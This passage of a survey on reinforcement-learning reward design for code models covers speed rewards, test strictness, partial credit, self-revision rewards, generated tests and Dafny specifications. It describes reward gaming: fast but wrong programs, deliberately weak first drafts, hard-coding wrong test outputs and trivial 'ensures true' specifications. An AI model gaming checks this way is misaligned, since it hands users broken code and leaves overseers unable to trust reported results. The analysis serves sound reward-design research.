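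The simplest reward they tried subtracts a charge for time. If c is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and d is the average running time in seconds, up to 10, the reward is

R = c − d/10

Chambon and colleagues' formula gives a reward of 0.9 to a correct program that takes 1 second. It gives about 0 to both a correct program that takes 10 seconds and a very fast incorrect one, although they describe it as a reward for the speed of correct programs.

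On the original competition tests, the linear time reward hardly distinguishes fast programs from slow ones. Those tests take 0.088 seconds on average, so doubling a program's speed adds only about 0.004 to its reward, whereas making it correct adds 1. A logarithmic version adds 0.10 for each doubling, but it also magnifies noise. A random delay of 20 milliseconds on a typical 65-millisecond test would lower a program's reward by 0.04. Qwen 2.5 7B had a main score of 18.0% when trained for correctness alone, 18.9% with the linear time reward and 18.0% with the logarithmic one.

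When Chambon and colleagues timed programs on the machines that were also running the training, an unchanged program's average rank among human solutions varied by 41 percentage points between the best and worst of repeated runs. They moved the timing to separate machines, where the standard deviation between runs was about 3 points.

They also had a language model write generators for larger test inputs, on which slow programs take noticeably longer. This raised the share of problems with enough variation in running time to support a speed reward from under 4% to 48%, and the team trained only on such problems. A rank-based reward lost most of its benefit when the team trained on the other problems instead. Halfway through training, 9.1% of attempts were correct and in the fastest 30%, compared with 16.1% on the selected problems.

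The direct time reward still worked poorly with better tests. Training for correctness alone on the improved tests gave a main score of 20.6%. Adding the linear time reward raised this only to 21.7%, and overall correctness fell from 46.9% to 43.1%. One remaining problem is that the reward doesn't account for how fast a solution to each task can be. A program that takes 0.1 seconds gets almost the same reward whether human solutions take 0.05 seconds or 5 seconds.

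### Six ways to combine correctness and speed

Chambon and colleagues then built their rewards from three signals:

- The correctness gate c is 1 if the program passes every correctness test and 0 otherwise. The stricter version in the last two combinations below also requires that the program give no wrong answer on the speed tests, although it may run out of time on them.
- The speed gate g is 1 if the program is fast enough and 0 otherwise. In the most successful version, the team ranks the program against the human solutions on each speed test and averages the ranks. The gate opens if the average falls within the fastest 30%.
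- The graded quality q is the average rank itself, from 0 for a program that is fastest on every test to 1 for one that is always slowest.

A second version of the speed signals uses time limits. It keeps only the speed tests that human solutions finish in under 2 seconds on average. It sets g to 1 if the program takes more than half a second on at most 10% of these tests, and q is the share of them on which the program times out.

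The six combinations convert the signals to a scale from −1 to 1. The correctness-only reward uses c, and the speed-only reward uses g. The additive blend averages the two. Multitask training scores half the tasks by correctness alone and the other half by speed alone. The collapsed reward gives 1 if both gates are 1 and −1 otherwise. The two-gate reward checks correctness first, and gives −1 to an incorrect program, 0 to one that is correct but slow, and 1 to one that is correct and fast.

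| Combination | Fast but wrong | Slow but correct | Fast and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Additive blend | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multitask (average of the two tasks) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Collapsed | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two-gate | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A program that is both slow and wrong earns −1 under all six.

Under the additive blend, a reliable slow program earns 0 and a fast program earns 0 even when it is wrong, so a policy loses nothing by trying the fast one. The two-gate reward makes the fast attempt worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half as often as the slow one. The collapsed reward seems to encourage the most risk of the gated rewards, because a slow correct program earns no more than a failure, so any chance of a fast correct program is worth taking.

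### Which combination worked best

The table gives the results with the rank-based speed gate. In each cell, the first number is the share of attempts that were correct, and the second is the share that were also in the fastest half of human solutions. CWM 32B is a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta.

| Training reward | Qwen 2.5 7B | CWM 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% / 18.0% | 69.8% / 30.7% |
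| Correctness only, improved tests | 46.9% / 20.6% | 71.5% / 35.6% |
| Speed only | 0% / 0% | not run |
| Multitask | 30.3% / 21.8% | not run |
| Additive blend | 35.8% / 25.4% | 68.3% / 49.9% |
| Two-gate | 47.6% / 29.8% | 70.4% / 48.2% |
| Collapsed | 46.2% / 31.3% | 70.2% / 50.4% |

The collapsed reward gave both models their best main scores, which are the study's headline results. Qwen rose from 18.0% to 31.3%, and CWM rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. Part of each rise comes from the improved tests, which help even when the reward ignores speed. The rest comes from the reward, which accounts for 10.7 of the 13.3 points for Qwen and 14.8 of the 19.7 for CWM.

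Unlike most of the kernel studies, this one estimates how much results vary between training runs. By its estimate, a difference of about 2 points between two single runs is statistically significant. The advantage over training for correctness alone is far larger. The collapsed reward's lead over the two-gate reward is much less certain, at 1.5 points for Qwen and 2.2 for CWM. With time limits instead of ranks, the lead was 3.1 and 1.9 points, so at least the direction was consistent.

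When only speed was rewarded, the policy solved no problems, as expected when a program that stops immediately with a wrong answer earns full reward. With the additive blend, Qwen scored about 11 points lower on correctness than when it was trained for correctness on the same tests. CWM lost only about 3 points and nearly matched the collapsed reward on the main score. A stronger model may produce fewer fast but wrong programs, and so have less opportunity to learn from them.

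According to Chambon and colleagues, an earlier system called Afterburner also summed its rewards, which were for format, correctness and efficiency. It used GRPO to train a model to improve an existing program, given that program's measured performance. The model's programs became more efficient overall, but the share that were slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. Summing allows this because a correct program keeps its correctness reward however slow it is. But the two-gate reward also gives a slow correct program more reward than a failed one, so these figures alone don't show that summing caused the increase. A model that solves more problems may solve the additional ones slowly.

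One likely reason the collapsed reward didn't make the policy over-ambitious is that it doesn't always penalize slow correct programs. When no rollout for a problem is both fast and correct, they all earn −1, so their advantages are all zero. A slow correct program gets a negative advantage only when another rollout for the same problem is both fast and correct, which means the policy can do better.

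The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from problems that it can solve only slowly. For Qwen, the share of training batches that gave no signal rose from 25% under ordinary correctness training to about 32% under the collapsed reward. For CWM, the larger model, that share fell by a tenth, because CWM already solved many problems on every attempt and could still learn from a speed reward on them, but not from a correctness reward.

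A third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, did lose some correctness. Training for correctness on the improved tests gave 60.0% correct and 28.7% in the fastest half, while the collapsed reward gave 55.7% and 39.6%. Chambon and colleagues describe correctness as preserved, but for this model that is true only relative to training on the original tests, which gave 54.8% correct. A two-gate reward that rewards speed in ten steps gave 59.6% and 36.3%, keeping almost all the correctness and most of the speed gain. A designer who cares more about avoiding failures than about a few points of speed might prefer it.

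Correctness also fell somewhat on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. For CWM it went from 56.4% to 53.9%, and about half of that drop also appeared when the team trained on the improved tests without a speed reward. The speed-trained model's median correct program was faster than the other model's on 82.9% of problems.

### Why coarse rewards beat fine ones

A graded reward worked less well than a gate, though it seems to give the policy more information. With the two-gate reward and ranks, Qwen's main score was 29.8% when the reward for speed was all or nothing, 27.5% when it rose in ten steps and 24.3% when it varied continuously. When Chambon and colleagues compressed the continuous reward so that every correct program received between 0.5 and 1, the score fell to 21.4%, barely above the 20.6% from rewarding correctness alone.

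The team argues that coarse steps remove some of the timing noise before it reaches the update. The size of the reward may also matter. Moving from the fastest 40% to the fastest 29% earns a full point if it opens the gate, but only 0.11 on the continuous scale and about 0.06 on the compressed one. Because the team didn't divide rewards by the group's spread, a smaller difference in reward produced a smaller update. Together with the milestone results on GPU kernels, this suggests that a few large rewards for reaching clear targets work better than small rewards for every gain. But neither study varied the noise and the size of the steps separately.

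The target also needs to be demanding but attainable. When the collapsed reward required an average rank in the fastest 80%, Qwen's main score was 22.9%. It rose to 30.5% for the fastest 50% and 31.3% for the fastest 30%. Correctness was 46.2% in all three cases.

A harder target produced over-ambitious programs. In one version, the team set the time limit for each test at the speed of the fastest 30% of human solutions on that test. Halfway through training, 31.0% of Qwen's programs were correct, compared with 40.9% under the rank-based reward with a 30% threshold. The share in the fastest half was also lower, at 19.4% compared with 26.8%. The fastest solutions on one test may be slow on another, so a program might have to combine the strengths of several human programs to meet every limit.

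A designer can catch some bad reward choices before training. Chambon and colleagues took human solutions of different quality, calculated what each would earn under a proposed reward, and checked whether better solutions earned more. Rewards that rose more steadily with quality generally did better in later training runs, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. The noisiness of the curve didn't predict success at all, which is some evidence that noise wasn't the main reason coarse rewards did better.

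### What the faster programs did differently

A rank-based scheme gives the same reward for a clever algorithm as for any other change that saves the same amount of time. To see which changes the policy had learned, Chambon and colleagues took the fastest correct program out of 20 attempts from CWM trained for speed and from CWM trained only for correctness. The speed-trained model's program was faster in 200 of the 224 cases with a clear winner. They then asked another language model to explain the difference and got usable explanations for 174 cases.

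In 47% of those cases, the speed-trained model won by reading input or writing output more efficiently. In another 34%, it made small optimizations such as avoiding temporary lists or stopping a loop early. It won through a refined algorithm in 6%, a mathematical shortcut in 6%, a better data structure in 2% and an entirely different algorithm in 1%. By a separate judgment, the running time of its solutions also grew more slowly with input size than that of the correctness-trained model's solutions in 13% of its wins. The same was true of the fastest human solutions in 22% of cases when compared with the same correctness-trained model.

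Most of the improvement was therefore real but modest, and came from changes a programmer could make without rethinking the problem. The judging model probably missed some of the more interesting improvements, because it picked the faster of two programs correctly only 68% of the time, and efficient input handling is easier to spot than a subtle algorithm. Chambon and colleagues suggest adding feedback about the kind of improvement. A bonus for better algorithms would have the same problems as any bonus for technique, including rewarding programs that only look advanced.

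The speed reward also had the side effect that trained models tended to leave out class wrappers and other structure that a larger program may need in order to call the code, because this structure does not make the code faster and the reward did not credit keeping it.

### Charging for length and imprecision

A reward can also count other costs against speed. *CUDA-L2* does this for the multiplication of matrices of 16-bit numbers, where a program can gain speed by calculating less precisely. Its reward is

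R = average of (speedup − α × error) − β × length

The error is the largest absolute difference between any number in the kernel's output and the corresponding result of a more precise 32-bit calculation. The length is how long the generated code is, and α and β set how heavily the reward penalizes error and length.

A correctness gate usually accepts any result within a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel with an error of 0.009 gets the same reward as an equally fast one with an error of 0.001, so the policy can use up the whole tolerance to gain a little speed. With the error term, losing precision raises the reward only if it saves enough time. However, the term uses absolute error, which can be larger for large matrices even at the same relative precision, because each number in their product is a sum of more terms. A value of α that suits small matrices may therefore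 be too strict for large ones.

Under the length term, a more elaborate kernel must gain enough speed to offset the penalty for its extra code. But short code can still be complex. *CUDA-L2* reports that for large matrices its policy shifted toward CuTe, a set of building blocks for GPU programs, and attributes this to the length term. CuTe lets a short program express a complicated plan for moving data through the GPU, so the penalty may have made advanced techniques easier to attempt.

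The penalties also allowed unusual designs. For one matrix with 8,192 rows, the policy added 128 rows of zeros so that it could process the matrix in blocks of 160 rows. The extra rows added about 1.6% more work, but the kernel ran 15.2% faster than a tuned version of NVIDIA's library. With the conventional block size of 128, it was only 0.4% faster.

*CUDA-L2* doesn't test either penalty separately or give the values of α and β. Across 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes, its kernels were on average 11.4% faster than the strongest setting of NVIDIA's library. But that result reflects the whole system, including additional pretraining and a search for reference material. Training the same model without each penalty in turn would show whether the error penalty made kernels more precise and whether the length penalty caused the move to CuTe.

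## Experiments on test strictness and partial credit

A designer can discourage slow programs without rewarding speed, by adding test inputs so large that a slow program runs out of time. Zheng and colleagues kept the reward pass/fail and varied only the tests. On hard problems, stricter tests had a much larger effect on how their models failed than on how often they failed.

### Six test suites for one starting model

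The team trained on competitive programming problems whose test inputs range from a few characters to more than a million. In five training runs they kept only the tests with inputs shorter than a threshold of 10^k characters, with k from 2 to 6. A sixth run used every test. The reward for each threshold was

R_k = 1 if the program passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise

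The runs used the same starting model, problems and training settings, so any consistent difference between the trained policies comes from the tests. The larger model was a version of CWM 32B with no prior reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues trained it in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with up to six calls to a Python tool, and working in a terminal for up to 72 turns. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning alone.

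They then evaluated every policy with complete tests on LiveCodeBench. For each program they ran the tests from the smallest input to the largest and recorded the first failure. A wrong answer or a crash counted as a correctness failure, and exceeding the time or memory limit counted as a resource-limit failure. The table gives averages over three runs of the 32B model with reasoning alone.

| Tests used in training | Resource-limit failures, hard problems | Correctness failures, hard problems | Solved, all problems |
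|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% | 61.7% |
| All tests | 8.7% | 49.0% | 61.6% |

Training on all the tests halved resource-limit failures but added 11.5 percentage points of correctness failures. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation of at most 3.3 points). Policies trained with intermediate thresholds fell in between, and the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly the same throughout. Zheng and colleagues call this trade-off the correctness–efficiency frontier.

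The flat solve rate is surprising because the reward based on all tests applies the same standard as the evaluation. One of the team's case studies shows how a stricter reward can hurt. Horizontal bars fall down a grid one row at a time, and the program must print where each bar ends up. The policy trained on the smallest inputs tried several shortcuts, saw that they gave the wrong output on the sample, and submitted a direct simulation of every step. It solved the problem in all five attempts. The policy trained on all tests gave wrong answers in all five. In the attempt that Zheng and colleagues describe, it began with a segment tree, a data structure that answers questions about ranges quickly. The simulation passed every test even though the problem allows grids with 200,000 rows, which would seem to require a clever method.

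The number of tests mattered less than their size. An older version of the dataset has more tests but few large ones. When the model was trained on this version, 28.9% of its programs for hard problems exceeded the limits, compared with 15.8% when it was trained on the newer version.

### Why the trade-off depends on the model's ability

For the 32B model, the trade-off appeared only on LiveCodeBench's hard problems. For the 7B model, it already appeared on the medium ones.

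The model's success rate with the efficient method can explain this. Suppose strict tests lead a model to attempt a fast program instead of a slow one. If it gets the fast program right 95% of the time, almost every resource-limit failure becomes a solution. If it succeeds 10% of the time, nine in ten of those failures become wrong answers, and the solve rate rises only slightly. That small gain can disappear if the model also abandons some simple programs that would have passed, as in the falling-bars problem. The efficient method is then over-ambitious for that model, so the right strictness depends on the model as well as the problems.

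### Checking slow programs for hidden bugs

A program that runs out of time may also be wrong. If many slow programs contained bugs, strict training might only be exposing errors that the time limit had hidden.

Zheng and colleagues checked this by rerunning the slow programs with 100 times the time limit. Depending on the setting and the threshold, 16% to 40% passed every test, so they were correct but slow. Between 1% and 11% gave a wrong answer. Most of the rest still ran out of time or memory. The team asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet several times whether each of these contained a bug, took the majority answer, and reviewed disagreements by hand.

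Together, the two steps reclassified 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures as correctness failures. The trade-off remained, and the policies stayed in the same order along it. However, the language model had to judge more than half of the slow programs in every condition, so the exact percentages depend on how well it recognises bugs.

### Partial credit for passing the smaller tests

Partial credit rewards a slow but correct program without treating it as a full solution, so it might avoid the trade-off. Zheng and colleagues tested this on the 32B model with a reward that rises by one sixth for each threshold the program passes. A program that handles only inputs up to 10,000 characters earns 3/6, and one that passes everything earns 1. A second version of the reward rises smoothly with the size of the smallest input on which the program fails.

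Both policies ended up on the same trade-off curve as the pass/fail policies, and the smooth version did slightly worse. Neither improved the final solve rate.

The team's explanation starts from the fact that the stepped reward is exactly the average of the six pass/fail rewards. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β). Averaging the rewards inside that exponential gives

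π_shaped ∝ (π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅ × π₆ × π_all)^(1/6)

where each π on the right is the optimal policy for one threshold. The optimal policy for partial credit is thus the geometric mean of the other six, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In a simplified example with only two thresholds, suppose the starting model writes a slow correct program 50% of the time, a fast correct one 10% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. Suppose also that passing earns the full reward and multiplies a program's relative probability by 9. With partial credit, passing only the small tests earns half the reward and multiplies the relative probability by √9 = 3.

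| Policy | Slow but correct | Fast and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Optimal for small tests only | 77.6% | 15.5% | 6.9% |
| Optimal for all tests | 27.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Optimal for partial credit | 53.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% |

In this calculation, partial credit produces a policy between the strict and loose ones, as in the experiment. But the strict reward also raises the calculated share of fast correct programs from 15.5% to 50.0%, while the solve rate in the experiment barely changed. The formula adjusts each output's probability separately, which real training can't do. It may therefore explain why partial credit stays between the other policies, but not why stricter tests produce so many wrong answers.

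Zheng and colleagues offer the formula only as intuition. They trained without a KL penalty, and they point out that the formula doesn't guarantee that partial credit stays on the curve. The formula also describes where training should end, while the usual argument for partial credit is about the start of training, when no rollout passes every test.

The team thinks partial credit failed because it carries no information about why a program failed. To test whether such information helps, they showed the model its own failed programs during training, with a summary of the test results, and rewarded it for fixing them. The 32B model trained with reasoning alone then solved 62.6% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.2% for a model that had the same number of extra attempts but wasn't shown the failures. On hard problems the two were almost equal, at 30.9% and 30.8%. Gains in the other settings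 were smaller and less consistent, so this is weak evidence that better information improves results.

### Extrapolating between model weights

Zheng and colleagues' main alternative changes the trained model directly. They take the policy trained on loose tests and the one trained on strict tests, and combine their weights, the numbers that determine what a model does:

new weights = (1 − α) × loose weights + α × strict weights

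Setting α to 0 gives the loose policy, and setting it to 1 gives the strict one. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two, and values above 1 extrapolate past the strict policy. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the loose policy and 0.52 in the strict one, it becomes 0.54 when α is 2.

Blended models fell on the same curve as the separately trained policies. Extrapolating beyond the strict policy continued the curve, with even fewer resource-limit failures and more wrong answers. For the 32B model with the Python tool, the solve rate stayed nearly flat for α between −0.5 and 1.5. It dropped at more extreme values, mostly because the models ran out of tokens before answering.

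The team also tested whether the correct programs had become faster by comparing the strict policy with the extrapolated model at α = 2. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. On problems where the strict policy's program took more than a second, they were 1.30 times as fast. A judging model attributed 47.9% of the improvements it examined to better algorithms or data structures, and 32.7% to efficient input handling and other small optimizations. Better algorithms explained a much smaller share in the experiments that rewarded speed directly, although the two teams used different judges and categories.

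The speed gain was measured only on problems that both models solved, so it doesn't reflect the increase in wrong answers. It also comes from an α outside the range in which the solve rate stayed nearly flat. Extrapolation itself needs no training, but the two policies must be trained first. Each run of the 32B model with reasoning alone took about 44 hours on 256 high-end GPUs.

The method may be more useful for producing a varied set of models. The models solved 47.2% of the hard problems at some values of α but not at others. Some of this variation is chance, since the team drew only ten samples per problem, but models with values of α further apart also overlapped less in the problems they solved. A pool of models from across the full range of α solved 88 of the 123 hard problems at least once, compared with 66 for the best single model. As with pass@k, this helps only a user who can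 sample many programs and recognise a correct one.

### Staged rewards in COBALT

Partial credit can do more harm when the model itself writes and revises the code. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to improve a program over several attempts. (They are a different team from those behind SIRL and pass@k training.) The model receives the problem, its earlier programs and one test that the latest program failed, and writes a new version. Hidden tests determine the reward:

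| Share of hidden tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

Chen and colleagues chose these stages because, in preliminary studies, using the pass rate as the reward led models to keep producing partly correct programs. They give no figures, but the break-even rule shows why this could happen. Suppose the current program passes 90% of the tests, and the model can keep it or attempt a rewrite that will pass either all the tests or none. If the reward is the pass rate, keeping the program earns 0.9, so a rewrite is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Under the staged reward, keeping the program earns 0.2, and the rewrite needs to succeed only about 27% of the time.

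A pass/fail reward would encourage the rewrite even more strongly, since keeping the program would earn nothing. The stages still help when every rollout in a group fails, because a program that passes half the tests earns more than one that passes none.

The complete method raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved after eight revisions from 22.7% to 31.7% for one model and from 32.3% to 38.5% for the other. These gains don't show how much the staged reward contributed.

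### Proportional credit for choosing prompts

Some systems nevertheless use the pass rate directly. In *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) trained an agent to choose, at each step, whether to keep a prompt unchanged, alter some of its words, or have a language model rewrite it. A separate model, which the training doesn't change, then writes a program from the prompt. The agent's reward is the share of tests the program passes, −1 if it passes none, and −2 if it doesn't run.

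On 500 short Python tasks, the trained agent reached success rates of 57.6%, 64.8% and 85.5% with three code-writing models. It did better than two existing methods of revising prompts and better than choosing among the same three actions at random. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues conclude that rewards based on partial test results improve correctness. The comparison with random choices suggests that learning which action to take helps, but it doesn't show whether proportional credit works better than a pass/fail reward. A task also counts as solved if any program in the sequence passes, so the success rates aren't comparable with ordinary single-attempt scores.

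In theory, this reward has a serious flaw. Each attempt earns its own partial credit, and a fully correct program ends the sequence. An agent that solves a task immediately earns 1 in total, while an agent whose programs pass 90% of the tests at each of ten steps earns 9. Unless later rewards count for much less, an agent does better by never finishing, as with the agent that kept picking up the key.

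The agent's limited control may protect it from this flaw. It sees only the prompt, not the program or the test results, and has three crude actions, so it would struggle to keep a program at 90% deliberately. The models in *COBALT* write the code themselves, so under the same kind of reward they can learn to repeat a program that nearly works.

A partial pass also means something different in each task. A short function that passes nine tests out of ten may have missed one special case, which a clearer prompt could fix. A competitive programming solution that passes every test except the largest may need a completely different algorithm. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, partial credit therefore rewarded programs that were not necessarily close to a full solution. Their 32B model also solved many problems outright, so it needed extra signals less than a weak model would.

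These differences could explain why one team found partial credit harmful, another found it neutral and a third recommends it, but no experiment has varied them separately. A useful experiment would train the same code-writing model with pass/fail, staged and proportional rewards. It would include some problems where failures usually come from small bugs and others where they usually come from a poor algorithm.

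### Rewarding improvement over earlier attempts

When a model makes several attempts, the designer can reward it for improving instead of for the quality it reaches. This should discourage the model from resubmitting a mediocre program, but it may also encourage it to start badly to leave more room for improvement.

*COBALT* adds a small bonus of this kind:

bonus = 0.1 × (new pass rate − best earlier pass rate)

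Comparing each new attempt with the best earlier one prevents a model from earning a bonus by breaking a program and then repairing it. The model also can't lower the baseline during training by starting badly, because Chen and colleagues collected the earlier attempts in advance and trained the model only on the next one.

The same design makes the bonus less meaningful than it looks. All rollouts in a group follow the same earlier attempts, so GRPO cancels the baseline they share, leaving mostly a small proportional credit of at most 0.1. The total reward is also capped at 1, which a properly formatted, fully correct program already reaches, so the bonus affects only programs that still fail some tests.

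Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, reward improvement much more strongly. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, review it and revise it within one response. The model doesn't see test results, but during training the tests score every version. A progress signal adds reward when a revision raises the score and subtracts it when the score falls. If the score stays the same, the model gets a bonus when the program was already perfect and a penalty when it wasn't. Since the model can't see the score, this pushes it to keep a program when its confidence is high and change it otherwise.

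An additional efficiency term rewards a good final program and improvement from the first version to the last, but it gives less reward when the model takes more revisions. The table shows the total reward for one revision, excluding the progress signal, which has half the weight of a correct final program. A "wrong" program here passes no tests.

| First version | Revised version | Reward |
|---|---|---|
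| Correct | Correct | 2.5 |
| Wrong | Correct | 3.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0 |

Under this formula, a model that writes a wrong program and then fixes it earns more reward than one that writes a correct program the first time. A model that could write a correct program immediately would get more reward on average by deliberately starting with a wrong one, as long as it could fix the program more than 60% of the time.

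This loophole is an inference from the formula, and the results are inconclusive on whether the model used it. When Jiang and colleagues removed the prompt that asks for revisions, the trained model solved 52.2% of LiveCodeBench, up from 37.8% before training, so it could still write a good first program. But it could also write worse first programs when the prompt asks for revisions. With the prompt restored, it solved 54.1%, and it made exactly one revision on 1,303 of 1,304 tasks in two other benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the first program is usually correct and needs only a brief check, but the count would be the same if the model wrote a bad first program and then repaired it. Scoring the first programs it writes with the revision prompt in place would test this directly.

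Jiang and colleagues also trained versions without some parts of the reward. Without the progress signal, LiveCodeBench accuracy fell from 52.2% to 39.2%, but on HumanEval, a set of 164 easier problems, it fell only from 94.5% to 93.3%. Without the efficiency term, LiveCodeBench accuracy fell to 42.4%. Both parts therefore seem to help on harder problems, despite the loophole. These scores come from the setting without the revision prompt, so they suggest that the rewards made the model better at writing programs but don't measure whether it got better at revising them.

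A designer can remove the incentive to start badly by treating the first version as an improvement from zero. If the first version scores r₀ and the last scores r_n, the total reward for improvement becomes

r₀ + (r_n − r₀) = r_n

The gains then cancel as in potential-based shaping, and the total depends only on the final program.

### When a test is wrong

Chen and colleagues also examined test suites in which some expected outputs are wrong, as they may be if a model wrote the tests. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests. A correct program then fails both tests, and the model may see one of those failures as feedback.

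Training had made the models more likely to follow feedback from wrong tests. The team counted revisions that made a program pass a wrong test it had previously failed. The count rose from 229 for the original Qwen3-8B to 855 after training, and in 435 of these the model hard-coded the wrong answer. Every test during training had been correct, so following the feedback had always been the right thing to do.

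Chen and colleagues then added training examples with swapped outputs, and the count fell to 85. On problems with wrong tests, the model trained without these examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4% accuracy over eight revisions, while the model trained with them rose from 47.7% to 50.5%. With the added examples, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, where the tests are right, dropped slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had become more reluctant to act on feedback for difficult problems.

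## Experiments with models that write tests, specifications and problems

In the experiments so far, the designer supplied both the task and the verifier. People take a long time to write good tests, specifications and practice problems, so some developers train models to write them. Each can fail in two opposite ways. A test may be so easy that every program passes it, or so mistaken that correct programs fail. A specification, which states what a program should do, may allow any program or require something no program can do. A problem may be so easy that the solver always gets it right, or so hard that it never does.

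### Tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and unit tests. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. For each problem, their method, CURE, samples 16 programs and 16 tests and runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on trusted tests that come with the problem, and counts a program as correct if it passes all of those.

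A simple reward gives a test 1 if all the correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise. CURE's derived reward also depends on the wrong programs. A test that all the correct programs pass gets 1 for each wrong program that fails it. A test that any correct program fails loses 1 for each wrong program that passes it.

The table applies both rewards to the earlier task of deciding whether two numbers in a list add up to a target. Suppose 10 of the 16 programs are correct, and 4 of the 6 wrong ones can pair a number with itself.

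| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simple reward | Derived reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1, 2; target 3; expects "yes" | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| List 5; target 10; expects "no" | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| List 1, 2; target 3; expects "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List 5; target 10; expects "yes" | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The simple reward scores the easy first test as highly as the useful second one. The derived reward gives nothing to tests that every program passes or every program fails. It penalizes the last test, which favors buggy programs over correct ones.

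Wang and colleagues derived this reward from the way they use the tests, which is to choose the program that passes the most. Let p_u be the share of tests that are correct. Let p₀₁ be the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A correct program passes only the correct tests, so its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

μ = p_u − [p_u·p₀₁ + (1 − p_u)·p₀₀] = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

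If μ is positive, adding tests provably makes a correct program almost certain to outscore a wrong one. The derived reward estimates each test's contribution to μ.

They compared the two rewards by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each:

| Error | Simple reward | Derived reward |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong program passes a correct test (p₀₁) | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| A wrong program passes an incorrect test (p₀₀) | 14.7% | 9.1% |

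If 80% of the tests were correct in both cases, μ would rise from 0.43 to 0.49. By the formula in their proof, a model trained with the simple reward would have to write about 28% more tests to give the same assurance. However, the proof assumes that the tests are independent. More tests won't help if the model overlooks the same special case in every test.

The full method raised the accuracy of the tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The share of problems solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points, and the share solved by choosing among 16 programs with 16 generated tests rose by 9.0. Choosing among 16 programs by GPT-4o-mini with tests from a smaller model trained with CURE gave accuracy 5.5 points higher, on average, than choosing with GPT-4o-mini's own tests.

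CURE scores programs only on trusted tests, so the model can't raise its programs' reward by writing itself easy tests. That protection disappears if generated tests replace the trusted ones. Wang and colleagues trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on tests generated by the smaller model, and it improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. A longer run would give the larger model more time to find wrong programs that pass the generated tests.

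### How an empty specification passes a proof

Unlike a unit test, which checks one input, a formal specification covers all of them. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can state a precondition ("requires") for the inputs the program accepts and a postcondition ("ensures") for what must be true of the result. The verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition on every accepted input. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs.

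The following program, adapted from an example in Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty:

```
method Max(numbers: array<nat>) returns (largest: int)
  ensures true
{
  largest := -1;
  for k := 0 to numbers.Length
    invariant largest >= -1
  {
    if numbers[k] > largest { largest := numbers[k]; }
  }
}
```

The verifier accepts the specification "ensures true" because "true" holds whatever the program returns. But the specification is useless, because when another program calls Max, the verifier uses only Max's specification, not its code, and so can't prove anything about the number Max returns. The precondition "requires false" is equally useless because it allows no inputs, which leaves nothing to prove. At the other extreme, the verifier rejects "ensures false" because no program that finishes can satisfy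 it.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a correct program with a correct specification may not verify without strong enough hints. One such hint is the loop invariant above, which states a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. A stronger specification usually needs more hints and can fail even when it is correct, so a reward for verification alone favors weak specifications.

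Yan and colleagues rewarded a model for writing specifications that compiled and verified. The share that verified rose, but the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling. The model left out clauses that it couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones.

They then added a reward for matching or exceeding the reference. It requires the verifier to prove two statements:

- Every input that the reference accepts, the new specification accepts too.
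- On those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

Suppose the reference postcondition for Max is that the result is at least as large as every element. "Ensures true" fails the second check because "true" doesn't imply that postcondition, and "requires false" fails the first. But "ensures false" passes both because a false statement implies anything, and only the ordinary verification step rules it out.

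With the new reward, the quality of the specifications stopped falling, but the verification rate was slightly lower. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, also improved on a harder set of programs built by chaining several functions together. Its specifications verified for 14.0% of them, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

### Scoring a specification by the wrong results it excludes

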